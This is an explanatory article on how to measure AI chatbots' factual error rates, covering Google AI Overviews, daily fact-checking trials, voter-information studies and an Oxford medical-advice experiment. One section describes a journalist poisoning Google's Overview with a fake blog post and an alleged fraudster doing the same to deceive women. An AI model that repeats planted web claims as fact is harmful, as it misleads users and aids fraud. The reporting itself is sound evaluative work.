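Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". In a fuller statement to Ortiz for *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the company also complained that Oumi had used one AI to grade another.

If the Overviews were marked wrong on every faulty question in SimpleQA, an estimated 3% of the test, then a third of the errors Oumi counted would not be errors, and the real error rate on the test would be about 6% instead of 9%. Webb replies that a Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about three points. But three points is a third of a 9% error rate. Similar scores also don't show that the original answer key was accurate, because Google removed easy questions too, which could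 offset the effect of removing faulty ones.

Google is also right that SimpleQA is a poor sample of searches. Its questions were chosen to be hard, which raises the failure rate, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes. But it also leaves out kinds of search on which Overviews may do worse, such as those about recent news. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased," the Overview read, directly above a Daily Mail headline about his death. The error rate on ordinary searches is probably still below 9%, because so many are easy, but the test can't confirm that.

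Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid", but that outsiders can only type questions into the public search page. Google could settle the matter by publishing the error rate for a random sample from its own logs. The error rate it has published, 28%, is for Gemini 3 without web search. Google says Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results, and Oumi's 9% is consistent with this.

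### Rebuilding the extrapolation

The number of wrong Overviews per hour is

W = N × a × e,

where N is the number of searches per hour, a is the share of searches that show an Overview, and e is the share of those Overviews that contain an error. The value of N comes from Google. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025), the company gave the figure of "more than 5 trillion" in March 2025, based on internal data from that January. Five trillion divided by the 8,760 hours in a year is 571 million, and 9% of that is 51 million. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten and got 57 million.

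Both sums set a to 100%. In reality many searches show no Overview, and estimates of the share that do vary widely:

- Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on 68,879 searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. When the researchers ran the same searches again in April, 18% produced an AI summary.
- Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the browsing of about a thousand US desktop users in January and February 2026, and found that about 42% of their searches triggered an Overview.
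- Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and saw an Overview on 13.7% of them.
- Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, simply assumed 50%.

With N and the 9% error rate held fixed, these shares give very different totals:

| Source of the share | Searches with an Overview | Wrong Overviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
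| None (every search counted) | 100% | 51 million |
| Chandler | 50% | 26 million |
| Agarwal and Sen | 42% | 22 million |
| Pew Research Center | 18% | 9 million |
| Xu and colleagues | 13.7% | 7 million |

Estimates of the share of searches that show an AI Overview differ partly because they were made at different times. Drecksler (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that the share rose from 15% to 43% in the year to July 2026. It can rise faster for one kind of search. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* reports that five of 98 searches for the names of global brands showed an Overview on July 1, 2026, and 63 of 100 did by September 30.

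Two studies from early 2026 found AI Overviews on 42% and 13.7% of searches. The gap probably comes from the different queries they looked at, since timing can't explain it. Agarwal and Sen observed whatever their participants searched for, while Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, took their queries from Google's public lists of trending searches, which are often just a name or a pair of teams. Two-word queries made up 41% of Xu and colleagues' sample, and only 3.4% of them triggered an Overview.

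The wording of the query matters even more. Queries that began with a question word triggered an Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all others. Such queries made up only about 8% of the sample. If they had made up 20%, Overviews would have appeared for 20.5% of all queries (0.20 × 64.7% + 0.80 × 9.5%), and the estimate of wrong answers would have risen from 7 million to more than 10 million an hour.

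### Why seven million is not a measurement either

Using 13.7% in the formula avoids assuming that every search shows an Overview, but it assumes that all searches show Overviews as often as trending ones do. A query trends when interest in it suddenly grows. Just over half of the queries in the Washington University sample were about sports, and only 0.5% were about health. The choice of days also affects the result, since the share with an Overview reached 32.1% on April 2, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission.

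Lists of trending searches include few about everyday needs. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, note that baby care and pregnancy account for only 0.05% of the episodes in an archive of Google's trends. They therefore took real queries on these subjects from a public collection of Bing searches. Of the 1,508 queries they entered into Google, 84% produced an Overview. Trending lists also miss unusual searches. A Google vice-president, quoted by TheCable, said that 15% of searches each year are entirely new. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not reflect Google's traffic as a whole.

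The formula's a and e are also not independent. The error rate has to be the rate for searches that show an Overview, and these differ from searches in general. Questions were 8% of the trending queries but triggered 36% of the Overviews. If Overviews are wrong more often on questions than on team names, an error rate averaged over all searches would be too low.

Most importantly, the estimate of seven million depends on the 9% error rate from SimpleQA. If 42% of searches show an Overview, Google displays about 240 million Overviews an hour, and a 1% error rate would make 2.4 million of them wrong. So "millions an hour" is plausible even if Overviews are far more accurate on ordinary searches than on SimpleQA. At that volume, "tens of millions" would require an error rate of at least 4%, which no study has established.

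### Unsupported claims and false claims

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the pages that Google cited supported the claims in its Overviews, but not whether the claims were true. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. It classified 89.0% of the claims as supported, 4.1% as conflicting with the cited pages, and 7.0% as absent from the text that the researchers could retrieve. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 verdicts, with equal numbers from each category, and agreed with 98.

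The sum of the 4.1% and the 7.0% is not an error rate, because it includes claims that may well be true. For example, one Overview stated that tickets for the Coachella 2026 music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages mentioned. The researchers also did not read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which made up about one in seven of the links. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the total would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%.

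Weather caused a different problem. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, but the researchers' software often collected the cited pages hours or days later, after the numbers on them had changed. Only 48% of claims in the "Climate" category counted as supported, although many were presumably accurate when Google displayed them.

A conflict with a cited page is better evidence of an error, but it isn't proof. One Overview called *Good Grief* the actor Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a director. Netflix gave the year as 2024 and The Hollywood Reporter as 2023, so either year would have conflicted with one of them. Another Overview seems plainly mistaken, because it described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon when, according to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

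A claim supported by the cited pages can also be false, because the pages can be wrong. When Oumi's software queried Google about when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview gave 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, but one of the linked pages, a Wikipedia article, gave both years. A checker that looked only for support could have accepted the wrong date. The share of claims that are false could therefore be higher or lower than the 4.1%.

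Unsupported claims made up 11.0% of the claims and appeared in 58% of the Overviews. An average Overview made 13 claims, so if unsupported claims had been scattered at random, 78% of the Overviews would have contained at least one. The actual share was lower, so unsupported claims evidently cluster in some Overviews.

Hu and colleagues instead compared the Overview with the "featured snippet", a passage that Google copies from a single web page and sometimes shows on the same results page. Human judges found the two inconsistent in 33% of the cases where both appeared. In those cases, at least one of them was presumably wrong or misleading, but the comparison doesn't show which.

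### Medical questions graded against physicians' criteria

An audit from October 2026 came closer to testing whether Overviews are true. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) at Northwestern University took 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI systems. They sent the questions to Google in mid-September, and 96.4% produced an Overview. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded the Overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. An answer might gain points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, for example, or lose points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

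The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Most of the criteria reward an answer for including something, and a short summary leaves a lot out, so losing the other 61.8% does not mean that 61.8% of what the Overviews said was false. Even on the accuracy criteria, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points and stated errors for 11%.

Two other results measure false or harmful statements more directly, and they seem to conflict. GPT-4.1 graded 861 Overviews on whether they were free of factually incorrect information, and 93.4% passed. But for 2,065 Overviews, physicians had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of those Overviews made at least one of them. Even among the Overviews that had passed the general check, 28% made at least one of the named claims. Perhaps the grader misses errors unless the criterion specifies them. Some of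 the named claims may also have been bad advice without being false.

The 22.2% applies only to questions where a physician had anticipated a particular mistake, and these may be easier than most to get wrong. HealthBench questions are also much longer than typical searches, with a median of 31 words. Agnoli and colleagues repeated their main analyses on 1,714 shorter questions and reached similar conclusions, so length is probably not the main problem. But the questions come from a benchmark, and nobody has weighted them by how often people ask them.

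The audit also found much weaker support for the Overviews' claims than Xu and colleagues had. The public version of HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. Human coders were more lenient, and correcting for the difference raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. For the health queries in the Washington University sample, 94.8% of claims were supported. Those claims came from only 74 Overviews, on trending searches, and a different model checked them, so the gap of nearly 40 points is weak evidence that Google's system got worse between April and September.

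Better-supported Overviews were not more accurate. The correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, and Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% against 39.2%). The share of unsupported claims was therefore a poor substitute for an error rate on these questions. Gemini may be answering largely from what it learned in training and adding links afterwards, though the audit could not test this.

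### Should a search for hot-dog champions count?

Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, published a blog post titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It described a South Dakota championship that does not exist and ranked him first. He was testing a theory from Lily Ray, a marketing executive, that anyone can get Google's AI to present them as an expert by writing a web page that says they are one. A day later, he searched for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. The Overview listed him first and cited his fictional victory in South Dakota.

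Adriance, Google's spokesperson, replied that the company's protections block most spam and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do" (Miami Herald reprint). This is a good answer if the error rate weights each query by how often people search for it. Hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so that query adds almost nothing to the rate, however reliably the Overview gets it wrong. But Germain was showing how little effort it takes to plant a falsehood, and the rarity of the search has no bearing on that.

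Someone who plants a falsehood may also be able to get people to search for it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that, according to the FBI, an Oregon man used manipulated Overviews to convince women that he was an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. A cautious person who met him would look him up, but searches about one supposed football player are a tiny share of Google's traffic. Even if every one of those searches returned a false answer, the average error rate across all Overviews would barely change.

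## The same question on another day, in other words or through another interface

Oumi tested Google's Overviews twice, four months apart, and Google changed the model in between. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, has tested more often, putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day.

### Twenty-two questions, seventy days

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from this project, came out in October 2026 and covers ten weeks. Its 22 questions range from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact wrote a benchmark answer to each question and scored the chatbots by hand on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on questions that matter to a democracy.

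Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

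A consistent chatbot can still be wrong. One that stated England's rule as the rule for the whole UK every day for seventy days would score well on consistency but make the same error each time.

Inconsistent answers are harder to interpret. If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the developer may have updated the model overnight, the model may have found a better web page, or the difference may be chance. Suppose a chatbot has a constant 30% chance of answering a certain question wrongly, and a tester asks it once a day. The chance that two consecutive answers differ in correctness is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Over ten weeks, its answers would switch between right and wrong about 29 times without any change in its error probability.

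### Separating chance, wording and time

A tester can separate the causes by varying one thing at a time:

| Source of variation | What the tester does | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation | Asks again in a fresh conversation | Wording, date, interface |
| Wording | Paraphrases the question, with several answers per wording | Date, interface |
| Changes to the product or the world | Asks again on later dates, with several answers per date | Wording, interface |

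The last two rows need several answers for each wording or date, because with only one, random variation looks like an effect of the wording or date.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in December 2026, takes the first approach. It repeats easy questions and measures the share that a model gets right every time. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Any such score depends on the number of repeats. A model with a 1% chance of error on each answer has a 90% chance of getting ten in a row right, but only a 37% chance of getting a hundred.

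A paraphrase has to leave the correct answer unchanged. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the day's BBC News reports over two weeks in February. The best got about 95% right, but *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI's summary of the same test, reports that chatbots were much less robust when a question's premise was slightly wrong. A fall in accuracy on such questions doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone, because the chatbot also has to notice the mistake and correct it.

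Full Fact looked at changes over time in an earlier trial. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article and again afterwards. Full Fact listed 39 major errors in five months. Some entries name several chatbots, so counting each chatbot separately gives 67 wrong answers. Full Fact did not publish the number of correct answers, so these figures cannot be converted into an error rate.

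Before Full Fact published its article about an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described the picture as real. Afterwards, all three corrected their answers. Chatbots that changed their answers often cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence that the articles caused the changes. A changed answer could also introduce a new error. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

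Facts also change, and models can keep giving outdated answers. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* describes a July 2026 test of 15 AI assistants on 50 questions. The true answer had recently changed for 44 of the questions, and roughly one in six answers to those was wrong, typically because the assistant gave the old answer. The assistants invented no changes on the six control questions. This is a small test from a search-industry site, but the direction of the errors is plausible. Its questions also presumably involve recently changed facts far more often than ordinary queries do. If one query in twenty concerned a recently changed fact, errors at this rate would add less than one percentage point to the user-weighted rate.

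If the answer to a question changes between dates, the cause could be a new model or a new web page. A tester can separate the two by fixing the model version, which is often possible through the developer interface (API), the channel programs use to query a model directly. Any lasting change must then come from the pages the model finds or from the facts themselves.

### How a stable average hides changing answers

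Rewording the questions can change many of a model's individual answers without changing its total score. In experiments by Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2025), total accuracy stayed stable, but on some benchmarks more than half of the individual answers switched between right and wrong. Their paper, *Rethinking Hallucinations*, introduces the term "prompt multiplicity" for the way a model's answers vary with the prompt.

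The switches can cancel out. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions in two different wordings:

| Result | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both wordings | 70 | 45 |
| Right only in the first wording | 0 | 25 |
| Right only in the second wording | 0 | 25 |
| Wrong in both wordings | 30 | 5 |
| **Accuracy in either wording** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Answers that switched** | **0%** | **50%** |

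A test that reports only accuracy would give these chatbots the same score, but their users would notice a difference. Chatbot A fails on the same 30 questions however people phrase them, so its developer could find those questions and correct the answers or add a warning. Chatbot B fails on only five questions in both wordings, but half of its answers depend on the user's wording.

Chatbot B's errors are also easier to detect. If a user asks each question in both wordings and accepts the answer only when the two responses agree, 45 of the 50 accepted answers are correct. Asking twice doesn't help with Chatbot A, which is right 70% of the time either way.

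The share of questions whose answers switch between right and wrong depends on how many wordings the tester tries. If each wording independently had a 30% chance of producing a wrong answer, 42% of questions would switch with two wordings and 83% with five. A figure such as "more than half" therefore can't be compared between studies that used different numbers of wordings.

### Why 1,540 answers are not 1,540 questions

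Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions on each of 70 days yields 1,540 answers. If 10% of them were wrong, the standard formula would give a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points either way. That margin would be much too narrow for a claim about UK civic questions in general, because the answers, like those to several questions about one reading passage, are not independent. A chatbot that is wrong about voter ID on Monday will probably be wrong about it on Tuesday too.

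Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent answers the sample is worth. For Q questions with k answers each, the effective sample size is

n(effective) = Qk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how closely answers to the same question resemble each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if a chatbot is always right or always wrong on a given question. At ρ = 0 all 1,540 answers count, and at ρ = 1 they are worth only 22. At ρ = 0.5 they are worth 43, and the margin of error is about nine points, six times as wide as the standard formula implies. Asking the same questions daily for a whole year would raise the effective sample size only from 43 to 44.

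A simple remedy is to work out each question's error rate over the ten weeks and compute the standard error from those 22 rates. Suzgun and colleagues instead wrote 150 new questions a day, which makes their test much better for estimating how often a chatbot gets the news wrong. But if a chatbot does badly one day, that day's questions may have been harder. Full Fact's fixed list keeps the difficulty constant, so it is better for detecting a change in the chatbot.

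The narrower margin can be right for a claim about only these 22 questions, because such a claim doesn't generalize to other questions. The remaining uncertainty then comes from chance and from differences between days.

### Error rates for voters' questions

American voting questions are a good test of these distinctions because several groups tried to measure how chatbots answered them in 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between states or even precincts and change with every election cycle. A chatbot can therefore mislead a voter with a statement that is true only for another year or state.

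The day before the November 3 midterm elections, news outlets across the political spectrum agreed that chatbots were giving voters bad information. But the error rates they printed came from different studies, question sets and months, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a comparison on a machine-run website.

A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voting logistics and found that 13.9% of their October answers were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% were liable to mislead a voter. Error rates varied widely between chatbots. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that one in three answers from Claude were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from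 ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 responses from six chatbots in June for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). It asked each chatbot 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. Fifteen were ordinary voter questions, on which ISD had consulted current and former election officials. The other five were leading questions about disputed claims, such as voting by noncitizens. A language model first compared the answers to the ordinary questions with a reference that ISD had compiled from official sources, and then seven analysts coded them by hand.

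In English, 6% of the answers to ordinary questions were outdated, 6% were otherwise inaccurate and 16% were incomplete or unclear. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4.

In a third project, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* explains that an answer could count as flawed for a clear partisan lean or for citing a foreign state-controlled outlet, so an answer with no false statements could still fail.

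| Study and questions | What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting logistics | Liable to mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| ISD, ordinary questions in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| ISD, ordinary questions in English | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| ISD, ordinary questions in Spanish | Outdated or inaccurate | 18% |
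| ISD, ordinary questions in Spanish | Not both accurate and complete | 45% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI, election questions | Failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

Much of the spread comes from definitions. For voting questions in English or unspecified wording, the two rates of outdated or inaccurate answers are close, at 12% and 13.9%. But ISD considered all of its 12% potentially misleading, while the study for Innovating for the Public Good classed less than half as many answers as potentially misleading as it classed as outdated or inaccurate. ISD could have justified a higher figure, because its coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a voter having a ballot rejected, missing a deadline or being turned away. By that standard, 29% of the English answers could have harmed a voter.

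The close match between 12% and 13.9% may also be a coincidence. ISD chose its states partly because they had recently changed their rules or faced lawsuits over them, which probably raised its error rate. De la Fuente and colleagues warn against treating the result as a national estimate. The studies also covered different chatbots, and the four months between them gave developers time to prepare for the election.

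Differences between individual chatbots should be read with the same caution. ISD based each chatbot's English score on 150 answers, one per question in each state. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, clearly better than Muse Spark's 61%. But Grok, at 66%, had only about seven more such answers than Muse Spark, and a second run could have reversed their order.

### The same questions in Spanish

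Translation, an extreme form of rewording, lowered the share of accurate and complete answers from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Every chatbot did worse in Spanish, with drops ranging from seven percentage points for GPT-5.5 to more than 20 for Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini.

ISD asked each question only once in each language, so any single difference between an English answer and its Spanish counterpart could be due to chance. The overall gap of 16 points almost certainly isn't, because it would be nearly three standard errors even if the six chatbots were always right or wrong together on a question, leaving only 150 independent results per language.

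Outdated and inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%, which accounts for six points of the gap. The other ten points came mainly from answers that had the core fact right but left out a condition or deadline. Spanish speakers were still 50% more likely to get an outdated or inaccurate answer. An average over all users would barely show this increase, since the combined rate would be 12.6% if one query in ten were in Spanish.

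Leading questions rarely misled the chatbots. No chatbot endorsed the false or misleading claims in ISD's English prompts more than 4% of the time, and the results in Spanish were similar. The chatbots seem to have handled well-known false claims better than the details of local procedure.

### What the developer interface leaves out

Anthropic objected that the study for Innovating for the Public Good had tested Claude partly through the developer interface, where some of its safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface (McQue's report for NPR).

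Anthropic's objection to what the test measured is fair, because a consumer chatbot adds hidden instructions, filters and sometimes special handling of election questions to the underlying model, and a query through the API may bypass all of these. The nonprofit's reply answers the objection if the nonprofit asked enough of the same questions on both interfaces at about the same time. With an error rate of one in three, a tester would need about 680 independent answers from each interface to measure the difference in error rates to within five percentage points. Even if the error rates were similar, the two interfaces might fail on different questions.

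ISD had the same problem because it queried five of its six chatbots through an API. It turned on web search and set the location to the relevant state, but de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that voters might see different answers in the apps. Meta offered no comparable API, so the analysts typed the questions into its chatbot, Muse Spark, by hand and reset its memory after each one. This different procedure could partly explain Muse Spark's low score.

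OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints about Full Fact's earlier trial. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a channel that isn't representative of how most people use AI. It said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". But Google ran this check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when many of the fact checks were already online. The retest changed the interface, the date and apparently the model, so it can't show which change improved the answers. Full Fact's results suggest that the fact checks could have accounted for some of the improvement.

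OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. This could well have made the task harder, and someone who uploads the picture might get a better answer. Still, a chatbot that can't see a picture should say so, but ChatGPT stated that fake pictures were real.

Testers have practical reasons to use an API. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that, in a 2024 test of voting questions, an API let testers send the same prompt to five chatbots simultaneously, which rules out differences in timing. Full Fact also pointed out that outsiders can't tell which model version a consumer app is using. An API test can therefore support a precise claim about a named model, but a claim about the app requires typing at least a sample of the same questions into the app itself. Even then, the questions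 would be the tester's own, without the earlier chats, added context and follow-up questions that de la Fuente and colleagues note real users bring to a conversation.

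## When ordinary people do the asking: a medical advice experiment

Testers can include the user by recruiting members of the public and letting them talk to a chatbot in their own words. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this for medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The Oxford-led team ran the experiment with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024, released a preprint in 2025 and published the final version in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

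### Ten patients, three models and a control group

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that start at home, from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, choosing one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and naming the conditions behind that choice. A participant's list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one that the four doctors had listed.

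Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same two questions.

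| A relevant condition named by | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group was better at naming a relevant condition than all three chatbot groups. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, so if 34.5% of chatbot users had named one, about 48% of the control group would have. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports the control group's share as more than 40%. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group", which understates how much worse they did on this question.

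The chatbots made no clear difference to participants' choice of what to do. The models chose correctly 56.3% of the time on their own, while participants in all four groups together did so 43.0% of the time. The published test statistics imply that no chatbot group differed from the control group by more than two percentage points, although with 600 answers per group the margin of error on such a difference is nearly six points. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) found a similar pattern with web searches, which slightly improved the diagnoses of 5,000 US adults but not their judgment of how urgently a patient needed care.

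### Where the right answer got lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 94.9% of cases when the model worked alone, 68.6% of conversations with participants, and less than 34.5% of the participants' answers. The share fell by about 26 percentage points between the first two stages and by at least 34 between the last two. Some of the gap may be due to the scoring, which favored longer lists because it didn't penalize wrong guesses. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

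To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, and the other nine did not.

One scenario describes a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, which is typical of a subarachnoid hemorrhage. Two participants told GPT-4o about the headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second participant left out an important clue that a doctor would have asked about, but GPT-4o's advice was wrong even for the symptoms it was given, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity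 to light can be a sign of meningitis.

These two conversations don't prove that the missing word caused the bad advice, since GPT-4o might have answered the same message differently a second time.

Participants were also poor at picking out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named afterwards, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant, asked to justify their choices, wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

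Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. A chatbot that doesn't ask questions loses much of this advantage, because real users seem to volunteer little. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, which contained only about 25,000 user messages, or between two and three each on average.

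*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes an inexpensive way to test for this weakness without recruiting anyone. It deletes the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checks whether the model notices that something is missing or answers confidently anyway. However, real people leave out whatever seems unimportant to them, not the second half of what they know, and what remains can look like a complete message, as with the headache.

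### The answer, the conversation and the decision

A tester can look for errors at three levels. The Oxford team scored conversations and decisions, but did not count the false statements in the models' answers:

- **The answer.** A grader checks whether a reply contains a false statement, which gives the factual error rate.
- **The conversation.** A grader checks whether the whole exchange gave the user what they needed, such as the name of a relevant condition.
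- **The decision.** A grader checks what the user concluded or chose to do afterwards.

An error in a chatbot's answer does not always lead to an error in the user's decision. Llama 3 misinterpreted one participant's kidney stone symptoms, but the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion. A user can also make the wrong decision when everything the chatbot states is true. If it buries the important possibility among several harmless ones, the user may stay at home when they should be in hospital.

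The published figures can't be converted into a factual error rate for any of the models. Two thirds of the conditions the models suggested were missing from the doctors' list, but "this could be a migraine" isn't false just because four doctors didn't list migraine. The experiment was designed to test whether giving people a chatbot helps them.

The decision error rate needs a control group to show the chatbot's effect. Participants who consulted a chatbot chose the wrong action about 57% of the time, but people without one did about as badly. An accurate report of the first figure alone would lead readers to blame the chatbot. Its effect is the difference between the two groups' error rates, which was close to zero for choosing an action. For naming a condition, chatbot users did clearly worse.

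The choice of scenarios also affects these rates. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* compares how accurately laypeople judge traditional test cases and cases meant to represent a particular use. Average accuracy was similar, at 60.9% for the traditional cases and 62.4% for the representative ones. But with the representative cases, accuracy on emergencies rose from 67.5% to 78.6%, while accuracy on complaints that needed only self-care fell from 46.7% to 34.6%. The ten Oxford scenarios were not a random sample of what people ask chatbots about, so the 57% rate isn't weighted by how often users ask about each kind of problem. The participants also weren't ill or frightened, which could have made them more or less careful.

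### Simulated patients did too well

Recruiting a thousand people is slow and expensive, so many developers use a second language model to play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for the real participants, and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard, so a tester could not correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing what to do, real participants scored only two to three points higher. For naming a condition,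 there was no relationship between simulated and real scores. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose correctly either every time or never, whereas real people varied.

GPT-4o probably still has knowledge of which symptoms matter when it simulates a person who doesn't. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports results consistent with this from a comparison of 31 simulators and 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than the people did and objected less often when something went wrong.

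Better simulators are possible. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people use a chatbot to answer 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice test, covering mathematics, physics and moral judgments. Training a simulator on some of these conversations raised the correlation between its results and real users' results by 22 to 26 points on questions it had not seen. This training required thousands of conversations with real people, and a simulator trained on physics questions may be no better at imitating a worried patient.

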